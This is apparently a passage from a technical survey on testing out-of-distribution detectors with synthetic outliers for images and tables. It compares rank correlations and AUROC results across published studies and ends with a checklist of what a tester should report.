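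As a control, De Jorge and colleagues include generated ID objects, such as cars and people, in their test set alongside 25 kinds of outlier. Whether these objects reveal that a detector is responding to traces of generation depends on the metric. Suppose outliers and generated ID objects each cover 1% of the pixels, and a detector flags everything generated. Its AUROC over pixels is still 0.995, because nearly all ID pixels are untouched. Its precision, the share of flagged pixels that belong to outliers, is only 50%. De Jorge and colleagues report a precision-based score, which would reveal the problem.

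They need this protection because they restore the original photograph around each object, which leaves the traces mostly on the object. Loiseau and colleagues describe their last step in two ways. In the main text, they add light noise to the whole picture and remove it with the diffusion model, but in the appendix they do this only to the painted region. If the whole picture goes through the model, the road has similar traces, so they do little to help a detector pick out the object.

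There is also evidence that training on generated content carries over to real photographs. De Jorge and colleagues trained a network to outline six kinds of animal using only generated animals. On real animals, it scored 93.1 out of 100 for overlap with the correct outline, compared with 94.8 for a network trained on real animals. The generated animals must have shared most of what identifies a real animal. This doesn't rule out traces that a detector could exploit, so the control is still necessary.

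### Whether the placement is realistic

No sample covers everything a detector will encounter, so researchers compare synthetic outliers with collected ones. Collected outliers also have placement problems. De Jorge and colleagues point out that street photographs from the web often differ from Cityscapes in the whole scene, so a detector's errors may come from the background instead of the obstacle.

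Loiseau and colleagues measured how well their 40 networks' scores on synthetic outliers predicted the same networks' scores on RoadAnomaly21, a set of real photographs of unusual objects on roads. The correlation was about 0.8 for AUROC, FPR95 and two other metrics on the 656 synthetic images that people had picked as the most realistic, and somewhat lower on all 23,040.

A correlation of 0.8 accounts for about 64% of the variation. The networks range from small, old designs to large, recent ones, and some of the correlation probably arises because good networks do well on everything. The study also compares networks with the detector score fixed, so it is stronger evidence for using synthetic outliers to choose a network than for using them to choose a detector.

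Crude synthetic data can predict real performance less well than ordinary photographs do. A separate experiment tested how accurately the same networks label foggy streets. Accuracy in real fog had a correlation of 0.78 with accuracy on ordinary Cityscapes photographs, 0.70 with accuracy under a standard artificial fog effect, and 0.89 with accuracy in fog from the image generator SDXL.

### Whether generated and collected outliers rank detectors alike

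In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that a test may not need collected outliers, because their generated set ranks detectors in much the same order as collected sets do. Their ImageNet results cover 32 combinations of network and detector. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation, calculated from those results, between AUROC on the generated set and AUROC on each collected set. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

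| Combinations | ImageNet-O | Species | OpenImage-O | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 20 with Vision Transformers | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 12 with convolutional networks | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Within any one network | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The transformers beat the convolutional networks by a wide margin almost everywhere, which inflates the figures for all 32. Among the transformers alone, agreement is lower but still strong, and the generated set predicts results on a collected set about as well as another collected set does. Correlations between the four collected sets range from 0.82 to 0.95 for these models.

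Detectors that run on different networks can rank differently on synthetic outliers than on real ones. On the generated set, an ensemble of ViT-B/32 networks beats the energy score on ViT-B/16, at 0.852 against 0.842, but on ImageNet-O it loses, at 0.881 against 0.920.

The perfect agreement within each network is impressive only for the comparison between Energy and the largest raw logit. Energy wins on two of the six networks and loses on the other four, and the generated set matches all six results. The rest of the ranking is easy to match because it hardly changes. All five detectors on the transformers use logits, and MSP is always worst, the entropy of the softmax probabilities is next, and the ensemble is always best. Mahalanobis distance appears only on the convolutional networks, where it is always last and close to chance. Nearest neighbours and ViM don't appear at all, although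 ViM is one of the detectors whose rank changed most between other tests. So the claim holds for similar detectors, but Mukhoti and colleagues have not tested it on detectors that work in different ways.

A detector's AUROC on generated outliers also doesn't reliably predict its AUROC on collected ones. MSP on ViT-B/16 has an AUROC of 0.757 on the generated set and from 0.598 to 0.908 on the collected sets.

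### Realistic outliers for tables

For tabular data, Steinbuss and Böhm (2020) vary the kind of outlier in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data*. They fit a statistical model to the ordinary rows of a real dataset and draw synthetic ordinary rows from it. Then they change one property of the model and draw the outliers from the altered version. They apply this method to 19 datasets, with outliers making up 5% of the synthetic rows.

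To check whether the synthetic ordinary rows were realistic, they trained a classifier on those rows and real outliers, then tested it on real data. With rows generated by their best model, a mixture of Gaussians, the median drop in performance compared with training on real rows was close to zero.

The detectors included the isolation forest, which scores a row by how few random splits separate it from the rest, and the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density around a row with that around its neighbours. LOF and the nearest-neighbours detector each used either 5 neighbours for a local view or 100 for a broad one.

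| Outliers | How they differ from ordinary rows | Ranking of detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Unknown mixture | Isolation forest and nearest neighbours do well |
| Global | Uniform over a slightly widened box | Similar to real outliers, with LOF-5 worst |
| Local | Each cluster's covariance is five times as large | LOF-5 best |
| Dependency | Normal values, but the attributes are independent | Local detectors best, isolation forest close to guessing |

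The detectors ranked in much the same order on global outliers as on real ones, even though a uniform distribution fitted the real outliers poorly. Unrealistic outliers can apparently still give the right ranking. But every detector had a higher average score on the global outliers than on the real data, so again the scores themselves did not match.

The last two rows show the risk of relying on the usual ranking. A bank worried about transactions whose amount and destination are each ordinary but unusual together would choose the isolation forest based on the real benchmarks, and it would be almost useless against those outliers.

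Steinbuss and Böhm warn that detectors' scores on local outliers depend directly on the factor of five used to widen the Gaussians. An ideal density detector's scores also rise with the number of attributes, as they do whenever outliers are drawn from a widened Gaussian. Because the benchmark's densities are known exactly, a tester can calculate the best achievable score for each dataset and report how far below it a detector scores.

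### Current scores on collected near and far outliers

Scores on collected image datasets also depend on outlier placement. Liang and colleagues tested ten detectors on one ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They used the usual split, in which near outliers are photographs of other everyday subjects and far outliers differ more obviously in content or style. The table gives AUROC for five of the detectors. LogitGap is their own detector, and ODIN is a variant of MSP that rescales the logits and slightly alters the input.

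| Detector | CIFAR-100 (near) | Tiny ImageNet (near) | SVHN (far) | Textures (far) | MNIST (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogitGap | 0.880 | 0.897 | 0.921 | 0.907 | 0.934 |
| MSP | 0.872 | 0.889 | 0.915 | 0.899 | 0.926 |
| Energy | 0.864 | 0.888 | 0.918 | 0.895 | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.836 | 0.848 | 0.912 | 0.927 | 0.901 |
| ODIN | 0.822 | 0.836 | 0.846 | 0.869 | 0.952 |

All ten detectors rank in the same order on the two near sets. The rank correlation between CIFAR-100 and the far sets is 0.75 for SVHN, 0.65 for Textures and 0.09 for MNIST, where ODIN rises from ninth place to first. Even with real images, the ranking on one set predicts the ranking on another well only when the two sets have similar placement.

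With ImageNet as the ID data, near outliers are still difficult for detectors that use CLIP without further training. When Liang and colleagues tuned LogitGap on synthetic outliers, its AUROC was 0.765 on NINCO, 0.815 on ImageNet-O and 0.803 on ImageNet-OOD. The average across the three sets was only 0.002 higher than with a fixed setting.

The most recent results here are for DUO, a detector that needs no class labels and computes its score from a diffusion model trained on ID data. It combines reconstruction error with the sensitivity of the model's internal activations to tiny changes in the input. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) compares it with several other detectors, including EigenScore (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which was proposed for near outliers, where earlier diffusion methods often fail. EigenScore measures how uncertain the diffusion model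 is about the clean image behind a noisy one.

| ID data | Outliers | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (far) | 0.810 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA (faces) | 0.427 | 0.544 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | Textures (far) | 0.709 | 0.813 |
| Human faces | Animal faces | 0.532 | 0.999 |

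DUO's average AUROC over 12 dataset pairs is 0.897, compared with 0.838 for EigenScore, but most of the improvement comes from far outliers. On the two CIFAR pairs, the detectors' scores are too close to tell apart with 500 outliers per test. Far outliers can also be hard to detect. Reconstruction error alone has an AUROC of 0.148 on SVHN, because house numbers are easier to denoise than CIFAR-10 photographs.

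CIFAR-100 includes classes for men and women, so photographs of celebrities are in-distribution under the object definition. A detector that recognised people perfectly would score about 0.5 on CelebA, so the result there isn't necessarily a failure.

DUO also tests synthetic outliers for tuning. To choose which layer of the diffusion model to read, Javid and colleagues rotate and flip ID images and keep the layer that best separates the altered images from the originals. When they instead used real outliers from one other dataset to choose the layer and noise levels, the average AUROC rose from 0.897 to 0.920, and they conclude that better selection could improve the detector. But all of the gain came from dataset pairs where the test outliers came from the same dataset as the tuning outliers, mainly CIFAR-100 against CelebA. Over the other eight pairs, the average fell by 0.002. The altered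 images were therefore as useful as real outliers for detecting outliers from datasets not used in tuning, even though they still show objects from the ID classes.

### Measures that the detector shares

If a generator places outliers using the same quantity that a detector measures, their placement largely determines the detector's score in advance, as with the percentile shell. SynOOD, the method in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, uses a ResNet-50's energy score to guide the generation of its training images. If these images were used as a test set, they would overstate the performance of the energy detector on that ResNet-50, and probably of other detectors that use its logits.

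Filters can have the same effect. Mukhoti and colleagues used an ensemble to filter their outliers, so a detector that measured disagreement within that ensemble would separate those outliers from ID images almost by definition.

Steinbuss and Böhm acknowledge that their own benchmark could favor some detectors. They make some outliers with a vine copula, a model of how attributes depend on one another, and other researchers have built detectors from the same model. They suggest excluding such detectors, which keeps the comparison fair but may rule out the best detector for the job. Where possible, a second test set made with a different generator is a better solution.

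A looser resemblance between a detector and the method that generated the synthetic rows is less worrying. Kernel density estimation, which estimates how densely the data lie around each row, gave scores that closely followed the true densities in this benchmark. Yet it was not the best detector, even though every synthetic row came from a known density. An unfair advantage seems to require the same measure on the same or a very similar model.

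### What to report

A reader can check the four premises only if the tester publishes the details behind them. The examples in the table are invented.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Model, version, prompts and settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5, inpainting, 60 object names |
| Space | Where the outliers were placed and where their distance was measured | Placed by prompt, measured in the features of a separate network |
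| Distance range | Distances of the finished samples, on a stated scale | 1.2 to 4 times the median nearest-neighbour distance of new ID images |
| Filters | Rule, threshold and share removed | Relabelling removed 14% |
| Contamination check | Number inspected, ID share and unclear share | 400 images, 2% ID, 3% unclear |
| Generator control | Scores of generated ID images | AUROC of 0.55 against real ID images |
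| Results by placement | AUROC, FPR95 and number of outliers in each range | 1.2–2: 0.71, 81%, 900 outliers. 2–4: 0.93, 33%, 1,100 outliers |

Averaging the scores in this invented test would give an AUROC of about 0.83, which doesn't match the score in either range. Someone who expects outliers close to the ID data should plan for an AUROC of 0.71 or less, because the filter probably removed some of the closest synthetic outliers. The report should also name any detector that uses the same measure or network as the generator or the filter.

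If a detector is meant to protect a classifier, Jaeger and colleagues recommend reporting the classifier's error rate on the inputs the detector accepts, averaged over all thresholds. They also object that even "near" tests usually omit smaller changes, such as an unfamiliar breed of a known animal, though a classifier may receive such inputs more often than inputs from a new class.

Even a small set of real outliers is worth adding to the test. A hundred independent ones, collected where the detector will be used, are enough to show a drop in score from 0.93 on synthetic outliers to 0.75 on real ones.
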